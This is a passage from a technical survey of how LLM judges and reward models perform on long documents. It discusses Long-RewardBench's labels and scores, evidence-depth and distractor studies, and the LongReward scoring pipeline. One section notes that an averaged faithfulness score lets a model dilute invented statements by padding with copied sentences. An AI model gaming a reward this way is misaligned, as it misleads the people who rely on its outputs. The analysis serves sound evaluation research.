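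Even within this narrow range of lengths, the amount of text seemed to affect accuracy. For six strong judges, average consistent accuracy on contexts of more than about 1,000 tokens was 64 percent when the responses were very short and 21 percent when they averaged more than 256 tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that long responses lower accuracy more than long contexts do. The padded answers in the conciseness split probably explain some of the effect of response length, since long responses are common there and the judges tended to prefer them.

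All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Scores generally rose with model size, and extra reasoning training raised one 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 47.0 to 51.4 percent, so current models would probably score higher.

### Making a worse answer about a long text

Long-RewardBench, which Tang and colleagues released in October 2025, takes its contexts from existing collections of long-text tasks. It has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings, the latter divided equally between sets of two, three and four responses. The pairs cover seven tasks:

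- question answering (240 pairs)
- summarization (200)
- in-context learning, where the model has to pick up a task from examples in the prompt (160)
- safety (140)
- answers with citations (100)
- code (100)
- mathematics (60)

In half of the pairs, the two responses come from different models. In the other half, one model wrote both responses, but Tang and colleagues gave it a worse input for one of them. For example, they cut 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the context or added 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distractor text. For some questions, they removed the documents that held the answer, and for some summaries, they cut up to half of the source.

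Cutting page 171 from the water company's report would lead a competent model to write something very like response A, which states a rise of 25 percent and shows no doubt. Such cuts are a good way to produce errors that a judge can detect only by checking the document. Pairs from two different models are less reliable for this purpose, because the stronger model may simply write better. Tang and colleagues don't report a blind judge's score, which would have shown how many pairs a judge can decide on style alone.

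The benchmark also has few questions about sets of documents. Tang and colleagues write that the question-answering pairs draw equally on single documents and on sets of documents, but in their count of all 1,900 items, 363 questions are about a single document and 5 are about several. Another 154 come from BABILong, a synthetic test that scatters short facts through unrelated text.

### Labels from word overlap

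The cuts and additions do not determine the labels directly. An automatic metric compares each response with a reference answer, and the response with the higher score becomes the better one of the pair. In the typical pair its score is 40 to 80 percent higher than the other's. For summaries the metric is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. In its simplest form, if that sequence has ℓ words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

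F = 2ℓ / (m + n)

Suppose the reference summary is "Maintenance spending rose 12.5 percent, from 48 to 54 million euros", and a wrong summary is "Maintenance spending rose 25 percent, from 48 to 60 million euros". Both have 11 words and they share 9, so the wrong summary scores 18/22, or 0.82. A correct summary, "The increase was 12.5 percent, to 54 million", has 8 words and shares 5 with the reference, so it scores 10/19, or 0.53. The wrong summary scores higher, so it would enter the benchmark as the better response.

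Most pairs won't be mislabeled this way, because a model that has seen less of a text usually writes a worse answer about it. But word overlap misses small differences, such as a figure or a "not", that often determine whether an answer is faithful. Like a judge with only a reference summary, it also penalizes true material that the reference leaves out. Some of the apparent errors that reward models make on this benchmark are therefore probably errors in the labels.

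### Scores by task

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of five models, without further training, chose the labelled response. The last row is the average across tasks, weighted by their number of pairs. The first three models are general language models, used as LLM judges. Skywork-Critic is a generative reward model and Skywork-Reward-V2 a discriminative one, each with 8 billion parameters.

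| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Skywork-Critic | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 65.4 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| Summarization | 57.5 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 80.5 |
| In-context learning | 84.4 | 59.6 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 80.6 |
| Safety | 37.9 | 73.8 | 66.4 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Citations | 49.5 | 78.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Code | 37.1 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
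| Mathematics | 80.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 57.5 | 83.3 |
| All pairs | 59.5 | 62.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 71.9 |

The small discriminative model did best by a wide margin. It has one advantage unrelated to reading ability, which is that it returns a number for each response and so always gives a verdict. Scores on short texts would not have predicted the results in this table. On RewardBench, a standard test with short prompts, Skywork-Critic scored 89.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, another generative judge, scored 81.5 percent there, but between 3 and 28 percent on each of the seven long-text tasks.

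### Do reward models collapse beyond 4,000 tokens?

Tang and colleagues report that the accuracy of strong reward models falls below 50 percent once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, which they describe as near-random judgment. The claim comes from a preliminary test of generative models on two tasks, with 150 items for each of seven ranges of length. Their results on the pairs of the full benchmark look different:

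| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Hermes-3-70B | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Con-J-7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

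Llama-3.3-70B was right three times out of four at 4,000 tokens. Two of the models did best at the greatest length, while the accuracy of the others fell, in some cases to almost zero. The effect of length therefore varied widely between models, and this variation needs explaining.

The rise at 128K is the harder of the two patterns to explain, because there is no obvious reason a judge would find the right passage more easily in a longer text. Changes in the mix of the benchmark's seven tasks explain only a small part of it. At 4K, summaries and safety make up 60 percent of the items and single-document questions only 4 percent. At 128K, 45 percent are single-document questions and none concern safety. Weighting Gemini's score on each task by the number of items at each length gives an expected accuracy of about 55 percent at 8K and 59 percent at 128K, but its actual accuracy was 49.0 and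 80.9 percent. Most of the rise must therefore come from differences between items within a task. Perhaps the two responses differ more in quality when the text is very long, so a judge needs less of the text to tell them apart.

The scores near zero can't be a matter of judgment at all. Guessing scores 50 percent, and to score far below that, a model must either prefer the worse response systematically or fail to give a verdict that the scoring program can use. If u is the share of items with a usable verdict and a the accuracy of those verdicts, the score is u · a. As long as the usable verdicts are no worse than guesses, a is at least ½, and so

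u ≤ 2 × score

By this measure, Hermes-3-70B gave a usable verdict on at most 19 percent of the pairs at 128K, and Con-J-7B on at most 2 percent. The input was too long for some models. Xu and colleagues list a limit of 8,000 tokens for OffsetBias-8B, which fits its scores of zero from 16K upward, and Con-J-7B has a limit of 32,000. Llama-3.3-70B accepts 128,000 tokens, and its score of 36.5 percent is compatible with usable verdicts on up to 73 percent of the pairs. Its decline may be partly a real loss of accuracy, but the published scores don't separate that from unusable verdicts.

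Tang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that nearly all models scored below chance before their training and taking it as a sign of serious trouble with the output format. But "near-random" is the wrong description of a model that gives no answer. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fix a format problem with a clearer prompt or a different way of reading the output, and because training that taught a model only the format would also raise these scores.

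### Two ways for a verdict to fail

Tang and colleagues read the outputs of generative reward models on long inputs and found two common patterns of failure. In the first, the model doesn't follow the required format, or it gives a verdict that ignores the context. They group these together because in both cases the model has lost track of part of its input, either the instructions or the document. A judge that should compare responses A and B and end with a letter might instead write a paragraph about water prices, or it might pick A because A is well organised. Format errors are easy to notice, and a developer can discard the output or repeat the call, but a verdict that ignores the context looks like any other and goes straight into the training data.

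In the second pattern, the explanation contradicts the verdict. The judge writes that page 171 corrects the figure to 54 million and that A is therefore wrong, then names A as the better response. Tang and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the models can evaluate long-context answers and fail only when they turn the evaluation into a verdict. That is plausible when the explanation is correct and the verdict is wrong. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation is less reassuring, because the model may have chosen on other grounds. A correct explanation doesn't help anyone who uses the verdict as a reward. Tang and colleagues give examples of both patterns but don't count how often each occurs, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the low scores.

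Xu and colleagues did count a related fault, on much shorter texts. They took six judges that explain themselves and had GPT-4o read the explanation behind each correct verdict, to determine whether the judge had decided by the right criterion. When only such verdicts counted, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The judges usually had the right grounds for verdicts about refusals and faithfulness, but often not for those about completeness and conciseness. These explanations agree with their verdicts, so a check for contradictions would miss the fault. (GPT-4o's own reading is fallible too, and its consistent accuracy on the benchmark was only 45.8 percent.)

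### The ranking scores

In the other 900 items, the reward model has to put two, three or four responses in order. Tang and colleagues give the scores for guessing as 50, 16.7 and 4.2 percent. These are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24, the chances of hitting on the complete order. The metric they describe is more lenient. It is the share of positions at which the model's order agrees with the labelled one:

rank match ratio = (1/N) · (number of positions with the right response)

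A random order puts the right response in any given position with probability 1/N, so guessing scores 50, 33.3 and 25 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.6 percent on sets of four, which is twice what guessing would score under the first reading and a third of what it would score under the second. Its average over the whole benchmark was 40.9 percent. This is above the 37.5 percent that Tang and colleagues list for random choice, but below the 43.4 percent that random choice would score with the metric they describe.

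GRM-Llama3-8B, a discriminative model, scored 55.7, 33.6 and 24.7 percent on sets of two, three and four responses. Guessing would produce roughly these scores under the lenient metric. If the scores required the complete order, the model would have ordered four responses correctly a quarter of the time while picking the better of two only slightly more often than chance, which is hard to believe. So the metric is probably the one described, which would make the listed chance levels for three and four responses wrong.

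Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the labelled response in 71.9 percent of the pairs but got only 41.0 percent of the two-response rankings right. The two tasks are the same, and this model can't misformat its output. The responses in the rankings may be closer in quality, but that would pull the score toward 50 percent, not below it, and 41 percent on 300 items is too low to be chance. The labels or the scoring of these items probably contain an error. Until someone finds it, only the pairs in this benchmark are worth relying on.

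### The rerun of 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on a sample of the pairs in the fall of 2026. The study is mainly about "decision models", which return a probability for each option in one step and write no text, much as a discriminative reward model returns a score. For comparison, it includes four generative judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. These had to output only a verdict and a probability, so no explanation could contradict the verdict. Across all the study's benchmarks, less than 1 percent of their outputs were invalid.

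The sample has 243 pairs with labelled lengths from 4K to 64K, spread over the tasks. The smallest decision model, Kev-4B, couldn't take inputs longer than 65,536 tokens. The columns for each length therefore cover only the 216 pairs it could process, with the number of pairs in brackets. The last column covers all 243 pairs and counts a missing verdict as wrong.

| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All 243 |
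|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |

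GPT-5.6 judged more than 80 percent of pairs correctly and did about as well on long contexts as on short ones, which is strong evidence against a general limit at 4,000 tokens. A weak judge can still lose a lot of accuracy as the text grows. Kev-4B was level with the much larger models at 4K but 25 points behind GPT-5.6 at 8K. Its further decline is less certain than it looks in the table, because its score of 44.4 percent at 64K comes from only nine pairs, of which it judged four correctly. One more correct verdict would have raised the score to 55.6 percent, about the same as at 16K and 32K.

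Subramanian's results also show how much an input limit can distort a score. Two other decision models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, can take only 32,000 tokens. They scored 45.9 and 45.5 percent on the full sample and 0 at 64K, but 73.8 and 70.4 percent on the pairs they could process. Anyone who saw only the first set of figures might wrongly conclude that these models can't judge answers about long texts, and readers of the 2025 table could easily make the same mistake.

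The length labels seem to be rough. Of the 27 pairs too long for Kev-4B, 9 are labelled 16K and 10 are labelled 32K, although all 27 exceed 65,536 tokens when counted with that model's tokenizer. These pairs were not especially hard for the other judges. Jev 1.14 got about 23 of them right, a better rate than on the shorter pairs. This matches the odd rise at 128K in the 2025 results and is another sign that the benchmark's longest pairs are easier than their length suggests. So when a judge's accuracy stays flat across lengths, as GPT-5.6's does, greater length could still be reducing it somewhat, with the easier pairs offsetting the loss.

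The rerun has no pairs labelled 128K and only 17 labelled 64K. Subramanian showed GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 each pair of answers in only one order, so their scores could partly reflect a preference for one position, though on short texts both rarely changed their verdicts when the order changed. With 243 pairs, a score near 80 percent is uncertain by about plus or minus 5 points. The prompt told the judges to prioritize correct facts and reasoning, and it didn't say that the supplied text was the only authority.

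Surprisingly, the scores stop at about 83 percent. GPT-5.6 made nearly as many errors on the shortest contexts as on the longest, so most of its errors can't come from the length of the text. Reasoning raised its accuracy only from 81.3 to 82.7 percent here, compared with 84.4 to 93.1 percent on JudgeBench, a set of short problems with checkable answers. Opus 5.5 was the best judge on JudgeBench, with 94.7 percent, but here it did no better than the much cheaper Haiku. Labels that reward word overlap would produce this pattern, because reading more carefully doesn't help a judge when the label is wrong. The pairs could also be hard in a way that reasoning doesn't help with. Human readers could settle the question by checking the pairs where GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 both disagree with the label.

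## Where the evidence lies in the document, and how much surrounds it

Longer contexts usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. The evidence may be further from the question, the judge may have to combine more passages, and there is almost always more distractor text. Results grouped by length, like those on Long-RewardBench, do not separate the effects of these differences.

### Four variables and the order of the responses

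The water company's case is 133,000 tokens long in total. Four passages matter, at depths of 19, 48, 60 and 86 percent of the report, and nearly everything else is distractor text.

Length and distractor text are hard to separate. If a context has E tokens of evidence and D tokens of distractor text, its length is

L = E + D

so adding filler around fixed evidence raises L and D by the same amount. An experimenter can still vary the kind of distractor, since a table of maintenance spending for 2022 is more confusing than an article about llamas.

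The depth of evidence can be measured relatively, as a percentage of the document, or absolutely, as the number of pages before it. If the company bound a second 200-page report behind the first, the note on page 171 would move from 86 to 43 percent depth, but the same number of pages would come before it. *NovelQA* (2024), which tested models on whole novels, found that the relative position of the evidence had little effect on how well they answered, but treated texts of more than 100,000 tokens as a separate difficulty.

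A judge may not need every passage that bears on a question. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a filter that starts from questions with two to five reference passages and discards any question for which one passage alone accounts for most of the value of the full set, as measured by a fixed model. The filter would probably discard the choice between responses A and B, because the note on page 171 is enough to refute A.

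A bias toward the response shown first is separate from these variables. In *Ada-LEval* (2024), models picked the most helpful of many answers to a question. With 16,000 tokens of candidates, a GPT-4 model from 2023 was right 82.0 percent of the time when the best answer came first and 38.5 percent when it was in the middle. With 1,000 tokens, the figures were 76.5 and 74.5 percent. The candidates filled the whole context, so the result shows the effect of response order and how length magnifies it. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models relied on evidence close to the question and also favored answer options that came early. A judge that reads the report and then the two responses can have both biases. Swapping A and B exposes only the bias toward response order, since the note stays on page 171.

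### Lost in the middle

The best-known result on depth is about models that write answers. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position from first to last. Accuracy was high when the passage was near either end and low when it was in the middle. According to the website LLM Stats, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1 percent with no passages and less than that with the answer in the middle.

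LLM Stats overgeneralizes when it adds that three years of newer models have not flattened the curve. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, planted 26 facts in a text close to the input limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model retrieved all of them regardless of position. But finding a planted fact is one of the easiest uses of a long text. Less is known about how position affects harder tasks because, as *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) points out, the common benchmarks of long-context reasoning leave the evidence wherever it occurs in the source document.

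The curve also depends on the model and the prompt. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) varied the position of one relevant document among nine fixed distractors for 800 questions. Compared with placing the document in the middle, a small transformer, the standard design for language models, gained 5.2 points when it came first and 7.5 when it came last. Two state-space models, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token, gained only when it came last. In tests on 200 questions, repeating the question before and after the documents gave a state-space model a 10-point advantage at the beginning that it otherwise lacked. A different template cut the transformer's advantage there from 7.0 points to 0.5. The models were small and the analysis exploratory, but a depth effect measured with one judge prompt may well disappear with another.

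Training data also affects how accuracy varies with position. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared models trained on different long-context datasets, with the relevant document at positions from 1 to 20. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on LongReward's data fell to about 40 percent accuracy as the document moved later, while models trained on LongCrafter's own data stayed nearly perfect at every position. The weaker models simply got worse toward the end, a different pattern from the one Liu and colleagues found.

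Researchers disagree about what causes the U-shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in untrained transformers and attributed it to their architecture. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as the original, attributes it to the mix of training tasks, some of which require recalling early text and others recent text. The two accounts are compatible if training can strengthen or weaken a tendency that comes from the architecture.

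On some tasks, models show no clear drop in performance when the relevant text is in the middle. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in a file and detected no effect of position, though it could have missed a small one. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) found no dip in the middle when models cited evidence from coherent documents, but the quality of their responses seemed to decline when the evidence came later in the document.

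### Moving the evidence under a fixed answer

To test how the location of evidence affects a reward model's scores, an experimenter would keep the responses fixed and move the evidence within the document. No published study seems to have done this with a trained reward model and documents as long as a book or an annual report. Three studies did something similar with shorter texts or a different kind of score.

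The cleanest test of position and length is a fact-checking experiment in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026). Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had five open models decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim, which is what a faithfulness judge does with a one-sentence response. They put all the evidence for a claim in one block and inserted it at 11 depths in a filler text about llamas, at four total lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The table shows three of the models' accuracy on the FEVEROUS dataset, with ranges running from the worst to the best of the four lengths.

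| Model | Claim only | Evidence without filler | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |

Qwen2.5-7B did worse with evidence in the middle of the longest text than with no evidence. Its score of 0.52 is close to what a model would get by giving every claim the same verdict, since about half of the claims were true. On another dataset, its accuracy fell as low as 0.33, which also suggests that it gave nearly every claim the same verdict or that many of its outputs were unusable. A reward model that gave every claim the same verdict would give A and B the same score.

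Depth and length also interact. With the evidence at 70 percent depth, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 0.83 in a 2,048-token text but 0.64 in an 8,192-token one. Qwen3-32B was not particularly weak when the evidence was in the middle. Its lowest score in the table for a text containing the evidence was 0.70, when the evidence was at the end.

The number of passages seems to matter even without filler. On HOVER, whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the five models scored 0.61 to 0.65 when given the evidence alone, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 on FEVEROUS. Neither depth nor distractor text can explain this gap, though other differences between the datasets might.

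In the second study, *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o judge whether fixed summaries were faithful, and reordered the source documents so that the ones most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. They conclude that the judge shows the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but the evidence is thin. Averaged over their five datasets, balanced accuracy was 63.3 percent with those documents first, 61.7 with them in the middle and 63.1 with them last. The middle was the single worst position on only two of the five datasets.

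Wan and colleagues rely on the average change in accuracy from the original order, which was largest when the key sections were in the middle, at 3.8 points, against 3.2 and 3.0 for the other positions. But this measure counts improvements as well as losses. On medical articles, for example, moving the key sections to the middle raised accuracy from 80.1 to 83.9 percent. The sources were also fairly short, averaging 800 to 7,600 words depending on the dataset, and one dataset had only 40 examples. The study does show that a judge's accuracy can change by several points when only the order of the documents changes.

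The third study concerns a reward for quotations. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, reward a model for quoting useful passages s while it reasons about a question x and document c:

r = 1 − ℓ(s | x, c) / ℓ(s)

Here ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood of the quotation's tokens under a small fixed language model, which is roughly a measure of how poorly the model predicts the wording. A reward of 0.86 means that the question and the document together reduce ℓ by 86 percent. When the same evidence sentence was placed 5, 50 and 95 percent of the way through the document, the mean reward was 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85. Position made little difference, but the small model only has to recognise a sentence that appears word for word in the document, whereas a preference between A and B requires working out what the sentence implies for each response.

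### A test that would isolate depth

The design of Behera and colleagues could be adapted to judges with few changes. Each test would use a question, two fixed responses and, as in the balanced tests described earlier, two versions of a document that call for opposite verdicts. The versions would differ only in one decisive passage. In the water company example, the original note corrects the 2024 figure to 54 million euros and the altered one confirms 60 million. A tester would place each version of the passage at, say, five depths, keep the rest of the document in the same order, and show the judge the responses in both orders.

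If A(d) is the accuracy with the passage at depth d, the effects to report are

start advantage = A(0) − A(½)

end advantage = A(1) − A(½)

with both differences calculated question by question. Two further conditions help to interpret them: the passage alone, which shows whether the judge understands it at all, and the document without it, where accuracy should return to one half. Unusable verdicts need a separate count, or a format problem at great length will look like a failure to find the passage. Repeating the test at several lengths would show whether the effects grow.

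Moving a passage can damage a real document, since a note may refer back to a table, and a funeral scene in a novel has to come after the death. Surrounding the whole document with unrelated text, then shifting some of that text from after the document to before it, changes the position of the evidence without reordering the document. For questions that need two passages, the distance between them is another variable.

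Cost can't have been the obstacle to this test. With 200 questions, five depths, two versions and two orders, it requires 4,000 verdicts, or 532 million input tokens if the documents are as long as the water company's report. At the list prices Kumar and colleagues give, the input would cost about $160 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $2,700 for Claude Opus 4.8. Output tokens would be extra.

### Burying the source and cutting it down

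More is known about the effect of distractor text. Kumar and colleagues hid the true source of each RAGTruth answer among irrelevant documents and measured the share of marked errors that Gemini 2.5 Flash found. That share fell from 92.3 percent with the source alone to 90.3, 88.7 and 87.3 percent with 2, 5 and 10 irrelevant documents. The judge found 60.7 percent without the source, so about 85 percent of the benefit of having the source remained with 10 irrelevant documents.

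A loss of 2 to 5 points is small, though the sources were only a few retrieved passages long. The experiment varied the number of irrelevant documents but not the position of the relevant one. Irrelevant documents are also easier to dismiss than the distractors in an annual report, such as other figures for the same company.

They also tried the reverse, cutting the source down to the three sentences most similar to each claim, about 11 percent of the text. On 166 answers, the judge found 92.7 percent of the errors with the whole source and 90.8 percent with only these sentences.

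That figure overstates how well the selection worked. When the judge got the source without those sentences, it still found 87.0 percent of the errors, or 94 percent of its recall with the full source. As with the wrong source, a judge that complains more also finds more real errors by chance, so false complaints are a better measure. The judge made 3.36 of them per error-free answer with the full source, 3.73 with only the selected sentences, and nearly three times the full-source number when those sentences were removed. The selected sentences therefore contained most of the evidence the judge needed, though it was slightly less accurate with them alone.

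Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by only half a point. The method is easy to copy, but the test had just 33 error-free answers, so the improvement amounts to about 16 fewer false complaints in total. Citations also suit contradictions better than invented claims, which have no source sentence to cite.

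Asking the judge to restate the source before judging did not help. On the longer summarization task from HaluEval, it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

### When selected passages are not enough

Selecting the sentences most similar to each claim works when one of those sentences is enough to confirm or refute the claim. Even then, this method misses omissions, such as the rise in contractors' rates that response A leaves out.

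Claims about a whole text cause a similar problem. Suppose a response says that the heroine of a novel never forgives her sister. The sentences most similar to that claim probably come from their quarrel, and the same sentences would be selected whether or not the sisters make up 300 pages later in a scene that doesn't mention forgiveness, so the extract is inadequate in the sense defined earlier. Claims that a character changes gradually, or that a report never mentions a risk, also depend on far more than three sentences.

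A correction can also be hard to find simply because it uses different words. The note on page 171 could refer to "reclassified capital items" without mentioning maintenance.

To avoid the effects of order, Wan and colleagues also recommend judging a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. This did almost as well as giving GPT-4o all the documents at once, with an average balanced accuracy of 63.3 against 64.1 percent over eight datasets. The method suits independent news articles, but applied to the pages of the water company's report, it would accept A's figure of 60 million euros, because the table on page 38 supports it and only the highest score counts. It would also reject a true statement that depends on evidence from two pages.

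### Attention and gradients inside a reward model

Tang and colleagues examined the internals of reward models to find out why the models make errors on long texts. They compared two measures on a synthetic task in which they knew which tokens were evidence.

The first, the fact-retrieval score, is based on attention. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens at every step of the output. If s is the set of k tokens to which a head gives the most weight and T is the set of evidence tokens, the score is

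FR = |s ∩ T| / |T|

averaged over the heads. If 5 of the 50 tokens in a note are among a head's top k, the head scores 0.1. A head that picked its k tokens at random from a context of n tokens would score k/n on average. With a fixed k, the score therefore tends to fall as the context grows, so it is better for comparing evidence with other text of the same document than for comparing documents of different lengths.

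The second measure estimates how much each token influences the output. Tang and colleagues call it integrated gradients, a name that usually refers to averaging gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Their formula is simpler:

IG = Σ | A · ∂L/∂A |

where A is an attention weight, L is the model's loss on the correct output and the sum runs over the heads of a layer. The product A · ∂L/∂A is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if that attention weight were set to zero.

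The evidence tokens had high influence scores, but they were among the top tokens for few attention heads, and much of the attention went to irrelevant text. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models answer wrongly because they attend to the wrong things.

The mismatch shows that evidence can affect the output without attracting much attention on average, which fits their view that the models have some ability to evaluate long-context answers but don't fully use it. It doesn't show that misplaced attention causes the errors. A few specialised heads may attend to the evidence reliably, and averaging over all heads would hide this. Transformers also tend to concentrate attention on the first few tokens of a text, regardless of their content, which uses up places in the top k. Because the second measure takes absolute values, it doesn't distinguish tokens that make the correct output more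 likely from those that make it less likely.

Other studies of attention have similar limits. LongCrafter's models gave the relevant document more attention than models trained on other data, and were also more accurate, but training could have changed both independently. Yi et al. (2026), in *Attention Basin*, come closer to a causal test. Moving the most relevant documents to the positions that receive the most attention improved the answers of ten models, but moving a document changes more than the attention it gets. A direct test would raise or lower a judge's attention to the note on page 171 without changing the report, and record whether the judge's choice between A and B changes.

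## Judge pipelines that split the document, tested against human preferences

A judge that overlooks evidence in a long document may do better if it reads the document in small pieces. LongReward, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2024, replaces one judgment about a long document with dozens of judgments about short texts.

### Four scores and their average

An LLM judge gives each response four scores from 0 to 10, for helpfulness (H), logicality (L), faithfulness (F) and completeness (C). The reward is their mean:

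r = (H + L + F + C) / 4

Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the judge in every step.

GLM-4 scores helpfulness and logicality from the question and the response, without the document. Logicality means that a response is consistent and that its reasoning and calculations are correct. One example of an inconsistent response dates the start of the Russian occupation of Kherson first to 24 February 2022 and then to 2 March. Both prompts include a few scored examples and require an analysis before the score.

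To score faithfulness, GLM-4 first splits the response into factual statements, each about a sentence long, and replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for. It leaves out introductions, summaries and inferences from earlier parts of the response. A search then retrieves the five chunks of the document, each 128 tokens long, that are most similar to the statement. GLM-4 reads the statement with these chunks and chooses full support (1), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). Full support requires a statement that is almost the same as part of the text, and partial support requires the text to back more than half of it. If the n statements have supports a₁ to aₙ, the score is

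F = 10 · (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

The procedure adapts FactScore, which splits responses into smaller "atomic" facts. Zhang and colleagues use whole sentences instead because this requires fewer checks and models often copy sentences from the document, which makes them easy to find there.

To judge completeness, the pipeline cuts the whole document into chunks of 4,096 tokens. GLM-4 extracts anything relevant to the question from each chunk, and a final call compares the response with the combined extracts. The water company's report would yield 33 chunks. The passages on pages 38, 95, 120 and 171 would be in four different chunks, so GLM-4 would have to find each one in only about six pages of text.

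### What one statement is worth

If a response has five statements with support scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 1, the scores add up to 3.5, so F is 7.0. If its helpfulness, logicality and completeness scores are 8, 9 and 8, the reward is 8.0.

If the statement with no support is invented, replacing it with a supported one would raise F to 9.0 and the reward to 8.5. In general, changing one of n statements from full support to none lowers faithfulness by 10/n points and the reward by 2.5/n. With 20 statements, the reward falls by only 0.125. A slightly clumsy presentation that loses one point of helpfulness lowers the reward by 0.25, which is more than an invented statement does in any response with more than ten statements. The FACTS Grounding rule is far stricter, since a single unsupported claim fails the response.

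A mean also lets a model dilute its errors. If one of five statements is invented, F is 8, and adding five sentences copied from the document raises it to 9. The extra sentences might also raise completeness, in which case only helpfulness could lower the score for adding them.

If the search misses the evidence for a true statement, the statement gets a 0, the same as an invented one, and lowers the response's score just as much. A miss can also raise the score of a false statement. The five chunks contain 640 tokens, about one page of the 200-page report. If the search finds the table on page 38 but not the note on page 171, response A's false claim of 60 million euros gets full support, and B's correct figure of 54 million gets none.

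The table shows how this could change the ranking. The scores for helpfulness, logicality and completeness are made up. A has three statements (the figure, the cause and the background on strategy) and B has two.

| | H | L | F | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, note missed | 9 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8.75 |
| B, note missed | 7 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| A, note found | 9 | 10 | 6.7 | 6 | 7.9 |
| B, note found | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.25 |

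The call that checks A's figure may never include the note. The completeness step might still catch the error, because its final call includes both the table and the note. But its prompt tells the judge to assess whether the response covers the key points, not whether the figures are right. A careful judge could count the missing correction as an omission.

A judge can find the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. *LongCite* (2024) had people check GPT-4o's judgments on 1,064 statements from long-document answers. GPT-4o matched the human labels 75.0 percent of the time on whether the cited passages supported a statement. It was generally stricter than the people, often because a passage contained "he/she" or "our method" without showing what the words referred to. LongReward's short chunks probably cause the same problem, since the pipeline resolves pronouns in the statements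 but not in the document.

If a quarter of the support checks on a ten-statement response were wrong by a full level, chance alone would give F a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is more than the 1 point F loses for an invented statement.

### Agreement with human preferences

Zhang and colleagues tested the rewards on 464 pairs of responses, all from a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had fine-tuned on long documents. They rated the responses by hand and counted how often each scoring method picked the response people preferred.

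All the questions came from LongBench-Chat, a set of only 50 that *LongAlign* (2024) introduced. Forty are in English and ten are in Chinese. The documents average about 36,000 words or Chinese characters. The designers avoided famous texts and questions that a model could answer without reading the document.

| Scoring method | Agreement with human preference (%) |
|---|---|
| LongReward | 66.2 |
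| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1 |
| LongReward without logicality | 62.3 |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8 |
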